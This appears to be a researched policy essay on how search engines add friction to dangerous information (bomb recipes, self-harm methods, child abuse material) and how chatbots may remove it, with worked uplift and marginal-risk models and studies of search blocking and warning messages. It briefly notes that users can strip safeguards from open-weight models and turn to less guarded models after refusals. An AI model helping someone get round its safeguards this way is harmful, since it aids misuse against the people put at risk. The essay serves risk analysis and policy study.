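# How search engines limit access to dangerous information, and how chatbots change it

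## What search engines do about dangerous information, and how a chatbot differs

A search engine catalogues web pages and, when someone types a query, lists the pages most likely to answer it. A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude writes the answer itself, using a language model, which is a system that a company has trained on very large amounts of text. Both give ordinary people access to a great deal of knowledge. A small part of that knowledge is dangerous because it would help someone injure themselves or others, and much of this dangerous information is not secret but available in libraries and on websites. Part of what limits its misuse is friction, meaning the time, effort, skill and exposure it takes to obtain and use information that is not secret.

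Search companies take some steps, most of them mild, to make dangerous information harder to find. The work of searching is also an obstacle, though nobody designed it as one. Chatbots do much of that work, so they may remove the obstacle.

### Three kinds of dangerous information

Know-how for violence means instructions for making or using explosives, poisons and other weapons. Much of it has legitimate uses in mining, farming or medicine, and the people at risk are usually not the ones reading it. With methods of self-harm, the reader is the person at risk, so a company that detects such a query can offer help as well as hide the information. Some other material, chiefly images of child sexual abuse, is itself illegal. The harm comes from making and sharing it, and almost nobody has a legitimate reason to look for it.

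Because of these differences, if a warning deters people from looking for abuse images, that is only weak evidence that a warning would deter somebody who wants to build a bomb.

### Why the instructions are public

Within hours of the Oklahoma City bombing in April 1995, someone posted a recipe for a similar bomb on the internet. Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed making it a crime to spread such instructions for criminal use. The Senate agreed, but House and Senate negotiators replaced her proposal with an order for a study, which became the Department of Justice's *Report on the Availability of Bombmaking Information* (1997).

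In a cursory search of the Library of Congress, a Department of Justice committee of lawyers and investigators found at least 50 publications largely devoted to making bombs and other weapons. It also found a single website that offered more than 110 texts. Some of the useful sources had nothing to do with crime, such as a 1918 publication on clearing rocks from farmland. The department concluded that anyone interested could easily obtain detailed instructions.

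That conclusion is only about finding instructions, and a count of titles doesn't show how many of the recipes work. The same report quotes a member of an online discussion group who had followed a recipe posted there and complained that he had nearly blown his arms off. The recipe had been easy to find, but either it was wrong or he had misread it, and another member's reply, which told him to quit snivelling, didn't help him work out which. The evidence that published instructions had led to real attacks was mostly circumstantial. Investigators had found manuals in the possession of people who built bombs and inferred that they had used them, although one suspect admitted copying a device from a magazine's account of a murder case.

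Feinstein's proposal became law in 1999 as section 842(p) of title 18 of the United States Code. The section makes it a crime to teach people how to build or use explosives, destructive devices or weapons of mass destruction, or to spread information on the subject, if the speaker intends the information to be used for a federal crime of violence or knows that a particular recipient intends to use it for one. The maximum sentence is 20 years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003).

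Because of the First Amendment, whether the US government can punish someone for publishing dangerous information depends on the speaker's state of mind. The Justice Department's lawyers argued that the government may punish speech that forms part of a crime, such as coaching an accomplice, but generally may not punish people for publishing facts they obtained lawfully, even if misuse is foreseeable. They also conceded that a bad purpose would be hard to prove when the publisher and reader have no contact. As a result, many dangerous instructions stay lawfully online in the United States, and search engines can find them.

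British law puts much more of the risk on the reader than American law does. Section 58 of the *Terrorism Act 2000* makes it an offence to collect, record or possess information of a kind likely to be useful to a terrorist, and since April 2019 it has also covered viewing a document containing such information online. The prosecution does not have to show that the reader planned anything. A reasonable excuse is a defence, and the Act's examples include journalism, academic research, and having had no reason to believe that the document contained such information. The maximum sentence is 15 years in prison.

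### How a search engine finds and ranks pages

The web has no central register, so a search engine has to find pages itself. Google describes three stages of search. In crawling, automated programs follow links from known pages to new ones and download them. In indexing, Google's software analyses the text, images and video on each page and may store the result in the index, a very large database. In serving, Google matches a query against the index and orders the matching pages by hundreds of factors, which can include the searcher's location and language.

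Microsoft's *How Bing delivers search results* lists the factors that Bing uses to rank pages, in rough order of importance: relevance to the query, the quality and credibility of the page, how earlier users behaved, how fresh the page is, location and language, and loading time. Credibility includes what Microsoft calls authority, which depends partly on what kinds of site link to the page and on whether the page exists to cause harm. Microsoft builds Bing on the assumption that people want authoritative pages unless the query clearly shows otherwise.

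### Where search companies add friction

The strongest measure is to remove a page from the index, which companies do sparingly. Google removes ordinary web results for reasons that include child sexual abuse, highly personal information, spam, requests from a site's owner and valid legal requests. It does not name instructions for violence as a reason. Its rule against content that could directly facilitate serious and immediate harm covers search features, such as information panels and suggested queries, but not web results. A page of bomb-making instructions can therefore stay in the ordinary listings unless there is another reason to remove it, such as a legal order.

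Microsoft removes pages from Bing that child-protection bodies in Britain, the United States and Germany have identified as hosting abuse material or giving access to it. In the United States it also blocks online pharmacies on a federal warning list. Microsoft acknowledges that the pages remain on the web and that people can reach them by other routes. Search engines can also remove the wrong sites. Windows Report's *Microsoft Blocks 1.5M Neocities Sites on Bing, Founder Blasts AI Support System* describes how about 1.5 million personal websites on one host vanished from Bing and from other services that rely on its index.

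Demotion moves a page down the list of results but leaves it in the index. Bing treats pages that promote methods of suicide, or that claim to sell opioids, as having low authority. Google may demote a whole site if it finds many violations of its policies there. But Microsoft says it gives people relevant results, even less credible ones, when their query shows a clear intent to find something specific. Demotion is therefore better at keeping people from finding a page by accident than at stopping those who search for something specific.

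Both engines offer a filter called SafeSearch. Google's version targets nudity, other explicit material and gore. Its strictest setting is the default for users who appear to be under 18, and most other users get a setting that blurs explicit images. Bing's version is similar. These filters are not meant to catch a page of technical instructions with no shocking pictures.

Both companies also suppress suggested queries. Google tries to keep dangerous and terrorist content out of autocomplete, the feature that offers to finish a query, and its staff delete bad suggestions that the software misses. Searchers can still type the whole query themselves, which is trivial for an expert but harder for someone who does not know what the thing is called.

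A search engine can respond to a query with a warning message that states a legal risk or offers help. Bing's *Keeping Trusted Content Visible in an AI-Powered Search World* describes Microsoft's practice as of May 2026. Software looks for signs of risk in the query and, on certain topics, puts a box at the top of the results with verified hotlines and support organisations for the user's country. The topics include self-harm, eating disorders, domestic abuse and medical emergencies. People who appear to be looking for child sexual abuse material get a warning instead, as they have for many years. The post does not mention weapons or explosives.

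Finally, a search engine can keep a record of what people search for. Bing uses a person's search history, location and device details to improve results, and users can delete their history through a privacy page. Microsoft presents this as a convenience, but police can sometimes obtain the same log, which can expose somebody with something to hide. Recording queries or conversations so that a company or the police can examine them is monitoring, and it adds friction only for people who think about it.

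Removal, demotion and filtering all count as blocking, since each makes it harder to get from a query to certain material. How common they are across the industry is difficult to establish from outside. Urman, Hannak and Makhortykh (2024), in *User Attitudes to Content Moderation in Web Search*, drew up an inventory for six engines from company documents and public statements, first in 2022 and again in September 2023. They sorted what they found into three practices:

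- Informing users, for example with a warning label: Google, Bing and the Russian engine Yandex.
- Reducing the reach of content, mostly by demotion: Google, Yandex and DuckDuckGo, with Bing mentioning it by 2023.
- Removing content: Google, Bing, Yahoo, DuckDuckGo and Yandex, most often because it broke a local law.

The researchers found no information for the sixth engine, Ecosia. Their inventory leaves out SafeSearch and is based on what companies chose to disclose. They also found no empirical study of how the practices worked across engines.

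They also surveyed 398 American adults on a single day in August 2022. The sample was representative by age, sex and ethnicity. The table shows the share who supported each practice, with the share opposed in brackets.

| Practice | Misleading content | Offensive content |
|---|---|---|
| Informing users | 84% (10%) | 85% (8%) |
| Reducing reach | 64% (22%) | 54% (32%) |
| Removing results | 58% (30%) | 43% (41%) |

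Support for demotion and removal was higher among people who believed that search engines are independent of political and business pressure. More conservative respondents were less supportive of almost every practice. Judging by these numbers, warnings are the easiest measure to defend in public and removal is the hardest. But Urman and colleagues asked about misleading and offensive content, did not define either term, and excluded illegal material. People might well be more willing to support removing instructions for making a nerve agent than removing offensive content.

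### One repair, done twice

All these measures act on pages, or on the path from a query to a page. They add to the work that searching already takes, which is easiest to see with a harmless task. Suppose someone owns a washing machine from about 1990 that fills and washes but will not spin.

With a search engine, she starts by typing "washing machine won't spin". Most results are about modern machines, and several involve reading an error code off a display, which hers does not have. She adds the brand and then the model number, which she finds on a plate behind the door. The results now include a scanned service manual for a related model, a forum thread from 2008 and a video by a man with a similar machine. The ranking has narrowed down the sources, but she has to decide which to believe.

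She reads in the manual that she should inspect the carbon brushes, and needs another search to learn that these are small blocks that carry current into the turning part of the motor. The forum thread covers what usually fails, the manual shows where it is, and a parts dealer lists three sizes. None of them deals with her exact machine, so she pieces the answer together. She fits new brushes and the motor hums, but the drum doesn't turn. Either the diagnosis was wrong or she fitted them badly. She now has to describe the new symptom in another search.

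With a chatbot, she describes the trouble in her own words and attaches a photograph of the plate. Her wording hardly matters, because the chatbot can ask questions, such as whether the water drains before the spin should begin. It draws on its training or on a web search, and she may never see which sources it passed over. When it tells her to check a brush, it also explains what a brush is. It combines the manual, the thread and the parts list into a set of steps for her model. When the motor hums, she says so and gets a revised diagnosis in seconds.

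That last exchange may show the biggest difference. A good librarian could have helped her find the manual, but only somebody who knows washing machines could have told her what the hum meant. The man in the 1996 discussion group needed the same kind of help but was insulted instead.

But if the chatbot gives her the part number for a different model, it will probably do so in the same assured tone as everything else, whereas on the forum she might have seen two people arguing about it. Whichever tool she uses, she still has to get the motor out without breaking a brittle clip, and to feel whether a bearing is rough or merely stiff. This takes tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and which written instructions do not fully convey. The more of it a task demands, the less any text can help a beginner.

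AI search falls between the two tools. It is a search engine that writes an answer from the pages it finds instead of only listing them. It selects and combines the information for users, with links underneath so they can check it. *From "Googling" to "Asking ChatGPT"* (Çetin, Stanusch and Faddoul, 2025) uses the term more broadly, to include chatbots. The boundary is blurring, since chatbots now search the web and Microsoft describes Bing as a service that generates summaries.

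The broader grouping does show a real change in where a company can intervene. A search company can delist a web page at any time, though the page still exists, while a chatbot company has to prevent or redirect an answer at the moment the system generates it. Çetin and colleagues call this the dual role of creator and censor. Delisting a page also has no effect on a model that was trained on it. In place of blocking, chatbots have to rely on safeguards, which are measures such as trained refusals and output filters that stop them from giving harmful help. When Bing's software flags a query as risky, it may withhold the AI answer and show the user the ordinary list of results instead.

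Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI model than without it, for good or ill. If the owner of the washing machine would have fixed it in three evenings with the manual and fixes it in one with the chatbot, her uplift is two evenings saved. If she would have given up without the chatbot, her uplift is a working machine. Nobody can do the same job for the first time twice, so researchers estimate uplift by comparing a group that has the model with one that doesn't. The result depends heavily on what the second group may use. If that group had no internet, the estimate would include all the help that the manual and the forum already offered.

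## The theory: why small costs might prevent harm, and why chatbots might remove them

The argument for friction is that small obstacles, such as a few extra minutes of searching, stop many people whose intention to commit a serious crime is weak or brief, or who have no idea how to act on it. It doesn't apply to someone set on killing people, who will presumably keep searching. The reasoning comes from writing on information hazards, Chinese censorship, everyday inconvenience and online privacy. Of these, only the work on information hazards deals with weapons.

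### Where the argument comes from

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk that comes from spreading true information, or from the chance that it will spread. Specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, can be dangerous, and so can a general idea if the person who hears it has the training to fill in the details. Drawing attention to a potent idea can also add risk, even when the idea is already in print. Bostrom called this an attention hazard. He argued that an adversary has countless ways to do harm and "faces a vast search task" in working out which is the most promising. Public discussion of a society's greatest vulnerabilities, Bostrom's example, does part of that search for the adversary. A chatbot that weighs up options for a single user would do the same, on request and in private.

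The word friction comes from the study of censorship. Margaret Roberts's *Censored* (2018), a book about the Chinese internet, divides censorship into fear, which is the threat of punishment; friction, which makes information harder to reach; and flooding, which buries it under distracting material. In *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2017), Roberts described friction as a tax on information, which stays available but takes time or money to get. People who want the information strongly and have the means to get it will spend the time or money, and the rest settle for something easier. She found that very few Chinese internet users spent either. In *China is weaponizing online distraction*, an interview with Henry Farrell, she said that internet users are mostly impatient, so a slight difference in ease can have a big effect on what they read.

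Fear, friction and flooding all have rough counterparts in the case of dangerous know-how. Britain's law against viewing terrorist manuals works through fear, as do search logs that the police can obtain. Search engines add friction when they demote results or leave out query suggestions. The web is also flooded with wrong and incomplete recipes, though not by censors, and readers have to sort through them, which a chatbot with good judgement would do for them.

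Scott Alexander (2009), in *Beware Trivial Inconveniences*, discussed the same Chinese firewall, which he had bypassed in an internet cafe with a free tool. He concluded that the government only needed a barrier annoying enough to discourage casual exploration. Similarly, a shop can advertise an $800 television with a $200 rebate, knowing that many buyers will never fill in the form. A blog that accepted contributions by email got very few, while its successor, which let people post directly, got a great many, though Alexander thought embarrassment was part of the reason. He admitted that he knew of no psychological theory that unified these examples. Without a mechanism, it is hard to say which people and which acts the pattern covers. Few people want a rebate very badly, so that example may not apply to people with stronger motives.

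The legal scholar Woodrow Hartzog and the information scientist Frederic Stutzman were interested in privacy. American courts tended to treat anything that anyone could reach online as public. Hartzog and Stutzman (2013), in *The Case for Online Obscurity*, replied that publicness comes in degrees. Information is obscure if it lacks one or more of four things that people need in order to discover or understand it:

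- Search visibility, meaning that a search engine can find it.
- Unprotected access, meaning that no password or privacy setting stands in the way.
- Identification, meaning a firm link between the information and a person.
- Clarity, meaning that an outsider can understand it.

Identification has no obvious counterpart in a set of instructions, but the other three carry over. Search companies can reduce search visibility but little else. Chatbots may affect clarity most, since they can explain jargon and supply background that a specialist author assumed. Hartzog and Selinger (2013) came close to predicting the present dispute in a related essay, *Big Data in Small Hands*, which argued that effort and expense had so far kept personal details known to only a few people, and that this protection would erode once powerful data tools became easy to use.

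### What the argument assumes

Small obstacles can prevent serious harm only if many of the people who form a harmful intention are impulsive or unskilled, and most of them give up early. None of these works tests this assumption on people who intend violence. Their evidence is about censored news, unclaimed rebates and gossip about acquaintances, so applying it to weapons is an analogy. The analogy seems most plausible for self-harm, where a crisis may pass before the person has found a method, and least plausible for an attack planned for months.

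The claim about skill has better support, at least in biology. In their review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) conclude that AI mainly gives lone actors information and help with troubleshooting, while their lack of expertise and the physical work still hold them back. But the people who most need a chatbot's help to understand the instructions are also the most likely to fail at carrying them out.

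### A worked example

Some invented numbers show how much depends on these assumptions. Suppose 10,000 people have a passing intention to do a particular kind of harm, and at each step of gathering information, 80% of those still trying carry on. After k steps, 10,000 × 0.8^k people are left. Suppose also that gathering the information takes four steps with a chatbot and ten with a search engine, counting each new query, choice between sources and contradiction to resolve.

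| | Search engine (ten steps) | Chatbot (four steps) |
|---|---|---|
| People who finish gathering information | about 1,070 | about 4,100 |
| Successful acts, if 2% of everyone who finishes succeeds | 21.5 | 81.9 |
| Successful acts, if the added people succeed at only 0.5% | 21.5 | 36.6 |

If everyone who finishes has the same 2% chance of succeeding at the physical work, the chatbot raises harm 3.8-fold. But there is good reason to doubt that the chance is the same for everyone. People who finish ten tedious steps without a chatbot tend to be patient, and patience presumably helps in a workshop or laboratory too. The roughly 3,000 people the chatbot adds in this example are those who would otherwise have quit. If only 0.5% of them succeed, harm rises about 1.7-fold, and if none do, it does not rise.

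The persistence rate matters even more. If a share p of people carry on at each step, removing m steps multiplies the number who finish by 1/p^m. Removing six steps multiplies it by 1.06 when p is 99%, by 3.8 when p is 80%, and by 64 when p is 50%. So the same chatbot could do great harm or almost none, depending on how easily people with harmful intentions give up.

Two simplifications bias the example's result in opposite directions. Real people differ, and those who have got through five steps are probably stubborn enough to get through a sixth, so shortening the end of a search should matter less than the formula implies. But the example assumes the chatbot only speeds up reading. If it also helped people work out what had gone wrong with their hands-on attempts, it would raise the success rate of the original 1,070. An increase from 2% to 3% would raise harm by half, even if the number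 of people stayed the same.

Searching also exposes people to detection. Suppose each query has a 1% chance of being noticed by someone who would act on it. The chance that at least one of ten queries is noticed is then 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.6%. For four messages to a chatbot at the same rate, it is 3.9%. But the rate may be higher for chatbots, because a person who explains a plan in full sentences reveals more than one who types three keywords. At 5% per message, the chance over four messages is 18.5%. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately, so by default its developer has no chance of noticing.

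Friction may also make the people who overcome it easier to spot. Stanford FSI's *China's Great Firewall Is Built on Friction-based Censorship, Says Margaret Roberts* reports Roberts's observation that the few who bother to cross the firewall tend to be the people the government most wants to watch. By analogy, someone who rewords a dangerous query ten times stands out from the merely curious, but that signal is lost if the first attempt works.

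### Objections

One objection is that determined people will get the information anyway. Hartzog and Selinger conceded in a 2013 essay about personal data, on the website of Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, that competent and determined searchers always find a way, but they said effort deters the less committed. The worked example can also include 100 determined people, 99% of whom carry on at each step. Of those who finish, 20% succeed. With the search engine, 18.1 of the 100 succeed, and with the chatbot, 19.2 do. The chatbot therefore adds about one success among the determined and, on the more cautious assumption, 15 among the casual.

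That answers the objection only if the two groups do comparable damage. If a determined group kills a hundred times as many people per attack, friction addresses the smaller part of the problem. Mauroni's *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech* quotes Rebecca Hersman and Cassidy Nelson's complaint that the field worries too much about a "lone wolf virus terrorist" and pays too little attention to threats from states and terrorist groups. Chan and colleagues expect states to gain less from AI in relative terms, because they can already do so much, but note that even a modest improvement could matter more when a state combines it with specialists and laboratories.

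Blocking information can also draw attention to it. Bostrom warned that an adversary who notices an attempt to conceal an idea may infer that it is valuable. His example was *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. One answer is to add friction that people don't notice, as when a search engine ranks a page fortieth. This is uncomfortable in a democracy, since people can't contest a measure they don't know about. Roberts described it to explain why Chinese censorship provokes so little anger, not to recommend it. Chatbot companies have less scope to hide friction, because a refusal is visible and the user can infer that the question touched on something sensitive. But a refusal doesn't provide the information, so a user who becomes curious still has to search for it.

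A harder objection to answer is that people who are refused by one service can try another, so the friction they face is only that of the easiest adequate route. *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* (Hobbs and Roberts, 2018) describes how blocking can backfire on the censor. When a government suddenly blocks something people are used to, some of them learn to evade the block, and the same tools give them access to material that was blocked long ago. A chatbot company that abruptly withdrew a popular kind of help might similarly teach its customers to use less guarded models.

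However, some substitutes take more effort. If the next-best route takes eight steps instead of four, about 1,680 people finish in the worked example instead of 4,100. Some are also less harmful. A man who can't work out how to build a bomb may pick up a knife, which will usually kill fewer people. Open-weight models weaken this defence. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) notes that developers can't take back copies of an open-weight model once they have released it, and that users can strip out its safeguards. If a capable model of this kind becomes easy to run, people will still have an easy route.

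Friction also hinders people who mean no harm, who are presumably most of those asking about explosives, poisons or pathogens. Roberts called the Chinese version regressive, because educated and affluent people get through while others go without. The same would be true here, because the friction that hinders a clumsy attacker also hinders an honest beginner. A professor of chemistry wouldn't notice the loss of a search result that a farmer or a student needed.

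Suppose, again with invented numbers, that keeping the six extra steps adds ten minutes for each of ten million legitimate users, or about 1.7 million hours in total, and prevents the 15 acts in the more cautious version of the example. That is roughly 110,000 hours, or more than twelve years, for each act prevented. Losing that much time may be justified to prevent a murder, but nobody would think it justified to prevent a broken window.

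Defenders of friction say it at least leaves access intact. In *Surveillance as Loss of Obscurity*, Hartzog and Selinger thought the central issue in debates about government surveillance was how to make surveillance "hard but possible", and one could want the same for access to dangerous know-how. Alexander likewise preferred a default that people can opt out of with some paperwork over outright compulsion. Bostrom was more wary of restricting information. He wrote that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to do nothing, because ignorance is often more dangerous than knowledge, and policies that restrict information have often served special interests.

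Finally, people object that the information is already on the internet. It often is, but a given person may still not find it, trust it, understand it or get it to work. The objection therefore leaves out most of the friction that affects risk. Bostrom thought it a mistake to suppose that discussing an idea can do no further harm once it is in the public domain.

The objection has some force, but it is stronger against some steps than others. Bomb manuals were easy to find even in the 1990s, and a chatbot that repeats a well-known page adds almost nothing. But a chatbot may also diagnose a user's own mistake, which could give them help that no page contains.

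### Marginal risk

How much risk a chatbot adds depends on what it is compared with. Kapoor and colleagues built a framework around this comparison, defining the marginal risk of open-weight models as how much they increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond what closed models, or older technologies such as web search, already make possible. The definition works equally well for a closed chatbot, with search as the baseline. Marginal risk is broader than uplift, which concerns what one person gains, because it also depends on how many such people there are and what defenders do about them.

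Their framework has six steps. An analyst first specifies the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have, then assesses the risk that exists without the model and the defences that society already has against it. Only then does the analyst look for evidence that the model adds to the risk. The last two steps are to consider how easily defences could adapt and to state the remaining assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues assessed seven earlier studies of misuse against this framework and found six incomplete. They stressed that the six were not necessarily wrong, but did not show an increased risk on their own.

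The answers vary widely with the kind of harm. If a model gives out biological facts that are also on Wikipedia, it duplicates an existing risk. Photo-editing software long ago made it possible to fake sexual images of real people, but open-weight image models made this much easier for people with no expertise, and Kapoor and colleagues found clear, documented harm as a result. This is probably the best real case in their paper for the friction argument, since the main change was that an old abuse became easy. It is also an unusually pure case, because the software produces the finished image and leaves the user nothing to build. They judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, but that was in February 2024 and applied to the models of the time.

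The choice of baseline can hide an increase in risk. Each new model may add little risk compared with the one before it, yet after three releases the total increase over a search engine may be large. Anyone who compares each release only with its predecessor could approve the whole series without ever measuring a large increase. Kapoor and colleagues mention other limits of their framework. It doesn't weigh risks against benefits, and it can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

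They also say in a footnote that access to information might not be a major barrier to a biological attack. If so, making information easier to get would change little.

### When information is the bottleneck

*Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) uses a risk-chain model, which treats a biological attack as a series of independent steps that must all succeed. Actors differ in power, roughly their skill and resources. An actor's chance of completing a step rises with power along an S-shaped curve. It is close to zero for weak actors, climbs steeply in the middle and levels off near certainty for strong ones. Power is distributed according to a power law, with a great many weak actors and very few strong ones.

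Whether weak or strong actors are the greater concern depends on the number of steps, because weak actors are more numerous but strong ones are more capable. In a simplified example with invented numbers, 10,000 weak actors each have a 10% chance of succeeding at each step, and ten strong actors each have a 90% chance.

| Steps in the chain | Expected successes, weak actors | Expected successes, strong actors |
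|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.01 | 5.3 |
| 4 | 1 | 6.6 |
| 3 | 10 | 7.3 |
| 2 | 100 | 8.1 |

The culprit is almost certainly a strong actor when there are six steps and a weak one when there are two. Sandberg and Nelson found the same pattern in their fuller model, where weaker actors quickly become the more likely perpetrators as steps are removed. This is the alarming result for anyone worried about chatbots, because a tool that removes steps would help the weaker actors that friction had held back.

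That result assumes that the steps are similarly difficult. If they aren't, the hardest step does the most to limit what actors can achieve. Montague (2023) highlights Sandberg and Nelson's own caveat that their conclusion about which actors pose the greatest threat might not hold if one step is much harder than the rest.

Suppose that weak actors each have a 10% chance of getting the information right and a one in 100,000 chance of doing the laboratory work. Among 10,000 of them, the expected number of successes is 0.01. If a chatbot raises the chance of getting the information right to 90%, the expected number becomes 0.09, which is nine times higher but still small. If the actors already had a 90% chance of getting the information right, raising it to 99% would increase the expected number by only a tenth, however easy the laboratory work was. Easier access to information makes a large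 difference only where a lack of information was stopping people who could have managed the rest.

On this reasoning, chatbots should matter most for harms that take little skill once someone has the information, such as fake images and some self-harm. They should matter least for harms like growing a pathogen, where much of the work depends on tacit knowledge. People have long expected that barrier to fall. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (2014), which disputes the belief that the spread of biological tools and know-how will arm amateur terrorists, quotes a 2003 article that said the home molecular laboratory was "not far off".

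In the studies Chan and colleagues review, AI has so far helped much more with digital tasks than physical ones. But they also cite an analysis according to which the tacit-knowledge barrier is overstated, and they describe robots that carry out laboratory procedures from AI-written scripts. If machines take over the hands-on work, information could become the limiting step again for people with access to those machines.

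Friction can also be added at other steps in the chain. *Anticipating Biological Risk*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, recommends layering safeguards across several steps instead of relying on one. Chan and colleagues single out DNA synthesis, where a supplier turns a digital sequence into a physical molecule. A check at that point applies to customers whether they learned what to order from a library book, a search engine or a chatbot.

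## Studies of search: what blocking, warnings and surveillance changed

How much harm friction could prevent depends on how readily people give up. Researchers have measured this on search engines and websites by tracking what people did when obstacles were added or removed. These people were looking for child abuse images, pornography, a photo-sharing app or censored news. None of the studies is about instructions for building weapons, and they mostly count searches and clicks rather than crimes.

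### Blocking searches for abuse images

In July 2013 the British prime minister called on Google and Microsoft to stop people from finding child abuse images through their search engines. That November both companies announced that they were removing such material from their indexes, filtering results and showing warnings for certain queries. Steel (2015), in *Web-based child pornography*, used public data on search volumes to examine what followed.

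He compiled 72 English search terms closely tied to abuse material and tracked their volume on Google from January 2011 to August 2014, alongside 100 terms for adult pornography. Searches for the abuse terms fell by 67%, while searches for adult pornography held steady. He also checked the abuse terms on Yandex, the Russian search engine, which had not taken similar steps, and found that search volume there did not change. Yandex was an obvious choice for anyone wanting a laxer search engine, so it seems unlikely that most of the missing Google searches moved to a competitor.

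The vocabulary of these searches changes quickly, and about a fifth of the most popular terms in 2014 were different from those in 2009. That probably doesn't explain the fall, because Steel drew up his list in 2014 from terms then in use. Ordinary turnover in slang should therefore have made those terms look more popular over time.

It is harder to tell which measure worked, because removal, filtering and warnings arrived at about the same time. The fall also began in July, when the prime minister's demand was in the news, before the companies' announcement in November. Steel dates the companies' first technical changes to the middle of the year as well, but the publicity may also have frightened some people into stopping.

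The number of queries can also fall without fewer people searching. Someone who used to try six phrasings in an evening, and now tries two and finds nothing, makes 67% fewer queries but may be just as interested. Steel also could not see whether people had moved to peer-to-peer networks, where users swap files directly, or to sites on Tor, a network that hides its users' identity and location.

Some of the most committed searchers had probably left Google already. Americans made only about 1.3% of the queries on Yandex, but they searched it for abuse material 33 times as often as their overall use of the site would predict. Because that traffic did not grow after July 2013, Steel concluded that these people had found Yandex before the blocking began. If so, Google's measures mainly affected people who hadn't looked elsewhere, as the friction argument would predict.

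This was also an easy case for blocking because aggressive filtering of these searches inconveniences very few lawful users. Filtering queries about explosives or toxic chemicals as aggressively would block many lawful users.

Search engines have been less thorough about suicide. In *Suicide and the Internet* (2008), Lucy Biddle and colleagues entered phrases that a suicidal person might use into popular search engines and classified the top results. The three sites that came up most often were all pro-suicide. When they repeated the exercise in 2014, they could still easily find information on methods. These audits measure how much friction a search engine imposes, but not how that friction affects the person searching. They do show that for years search engines imposed little friction in one of the areas where, in theory, it should help most.

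### Warnings on a decoy website

Steel had to infer the effect of warnings from a before-and-after comparison, but Jeremy Prichard, a criminologist at the University of Tasmania, and his colleagues were able to assign warnings at random. They commissioned a fitness website aimed at young men and placed a fake advertisement on it for "barely legal" pornography, as a substitute for abuse images, which they could not legally or ethically offer. The visitors did not know they were in an experiment.

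*Effects of automated messages on internet users* (Prichard, Wortley and colleagues, 2021) studied 419 people who clicked on an advertisement for a fake pornography site. Some went straight to the site's entrance page. The rest first saw one of four warnings: that the material could harm viewers, that it could harm the people in it, that police can trace a computer's internet address, or that the material might be illegal. The warnings about police and the law worked best. About half of the people who saw them tried to enter the site, compared with 73% of those who saw no warning.

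The team ran two more experiments of this kind. *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images* (Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues, 2022) used a fake site that offered free pornography to anyone who uploaded a sexual picture of a woman. The warning said it is a crime to share sexual images of people who look under 18, and one version added a short animation of a man being arrested. *The effect of therapeutic and deterrent messages on Internet users* (Prichard, Wortley and colleagues, 2024) returned to "barely legal" pornography and compared a threatening message with messages that encouraged people to seek help.

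| What the fake site offered | People who clicked | Tried to enter, no warning | Tried to enter after a warning | Estimated share of would-be entrants who carried on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Barely legal" pornography (2021) | 419 | 73% | 48–62% | 66–85% |
| Free pornography for uploading a picture (2022) | 528 | 60% | 38–43% | 63–72% |
| "Barely legal" pornography (2024) | 474 | about 75% | 35–47% | 47–63% |

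The last column divides the rate in the warned groups by the rate in the unwarned group. This ratio is the closest thing in this literature to a measurement of p, the share of people who carry on at each step, which was 80% in the previous section's worked example. Most of the ratios are below 80%, but a warning about the police is more alarming than an extra query, so an ordinary search step presumably loses fewer people.

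These men also lost little by giving up. They had come to read about fitness, clicked on an advertisement, and could find other pornography within seconds. A man who has spent weeks planning an attack would lose more. The experiments are therefore good evidence that a small obstacle stops casual visitors, but weak evidence about anyone else. They also don't show where the men went after turning back.

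In the 2024 experiment, messages did not have to frighten people to interrupt them, which is encouraging for self-harm, where nobody would want to threaten the reader. The odds of turning back were five times as high among men who saw the threatening message as among those who saw no warning, and three to four times as high among those who saw messages offering help. However, these men were looking for pornography and were not in a crisis.

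### Warnings on real searches

In February 2021, the pornography website Pornhub began showing a warning to British users who searched for terms associated with child abuse. In March 2022 it added a chatbot called reThink, which directed people to Stop It Now, an anonymous helpline. The chatbot used buttons and prewritten replies, not a language model. *reThink Chatbot Evaluation* (Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues, 2024) covers the period up to August 2023, by which time the site had shown the warning about 4.4 million times.

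In the year from May 2022, almost 2.2 million sessions triggered at least one warning, and nearly 82% of those triggered only one. Some of those people would have stopped after a single search even without a warning, but nobody knows how many, because the researchers had no data from before the warnings began. A session also covers only one browser on one device, so somebody who changed devices or used a private window counted as a new visitor.

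A better comparison comes from July 2023, when Pornhub switched the chatbot off for about four weeks but left the warning in place. The table shows how often searches triggered a warning in July of 2021, 2022 and 2023.

| Month | What users saw | Searches that triggered a warning |
|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | Warning only | 0.101% |
| July 2022 | Warning and chatbot | 0.080% |
| July 2023 | Warning only | 0.088% |

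The chatbot's own effect is probably small. The rate was lowest while it was running, which is consistent with it helping, but other things change in a year, and the wording of the warning had changed twice shortly before the chatbot was turned off. Users saw a warning without a chatbot in both 2021 and 2023, yet the figures for those two years differ by more than the figures for 2022 and 2023 do.

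About a third of the warned sessions began with a prohibited search, which suggests that the user had come to the site to look for abuse material. Scanlan and colleagues found that these users typically stayed after the warning and watched other videos on the site. This is an improvement, because those videos were legal. The researchers could not tell how many people also looked for abuse material elsewhere.

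Few people took up the offer of help. The chatbot appeared about 2.8 million times and led to 1,656 requests for information, 490 visits to the helpline's website and at least 68 calls or chats. Its effect also faded, most noticeably after the first three months. Scanlan and colleagues suspected that the same people kept seeing the same message and learned to ignore it. In around 5,600 sessions, users kept triggering warnings without visibly changing what they searched for.

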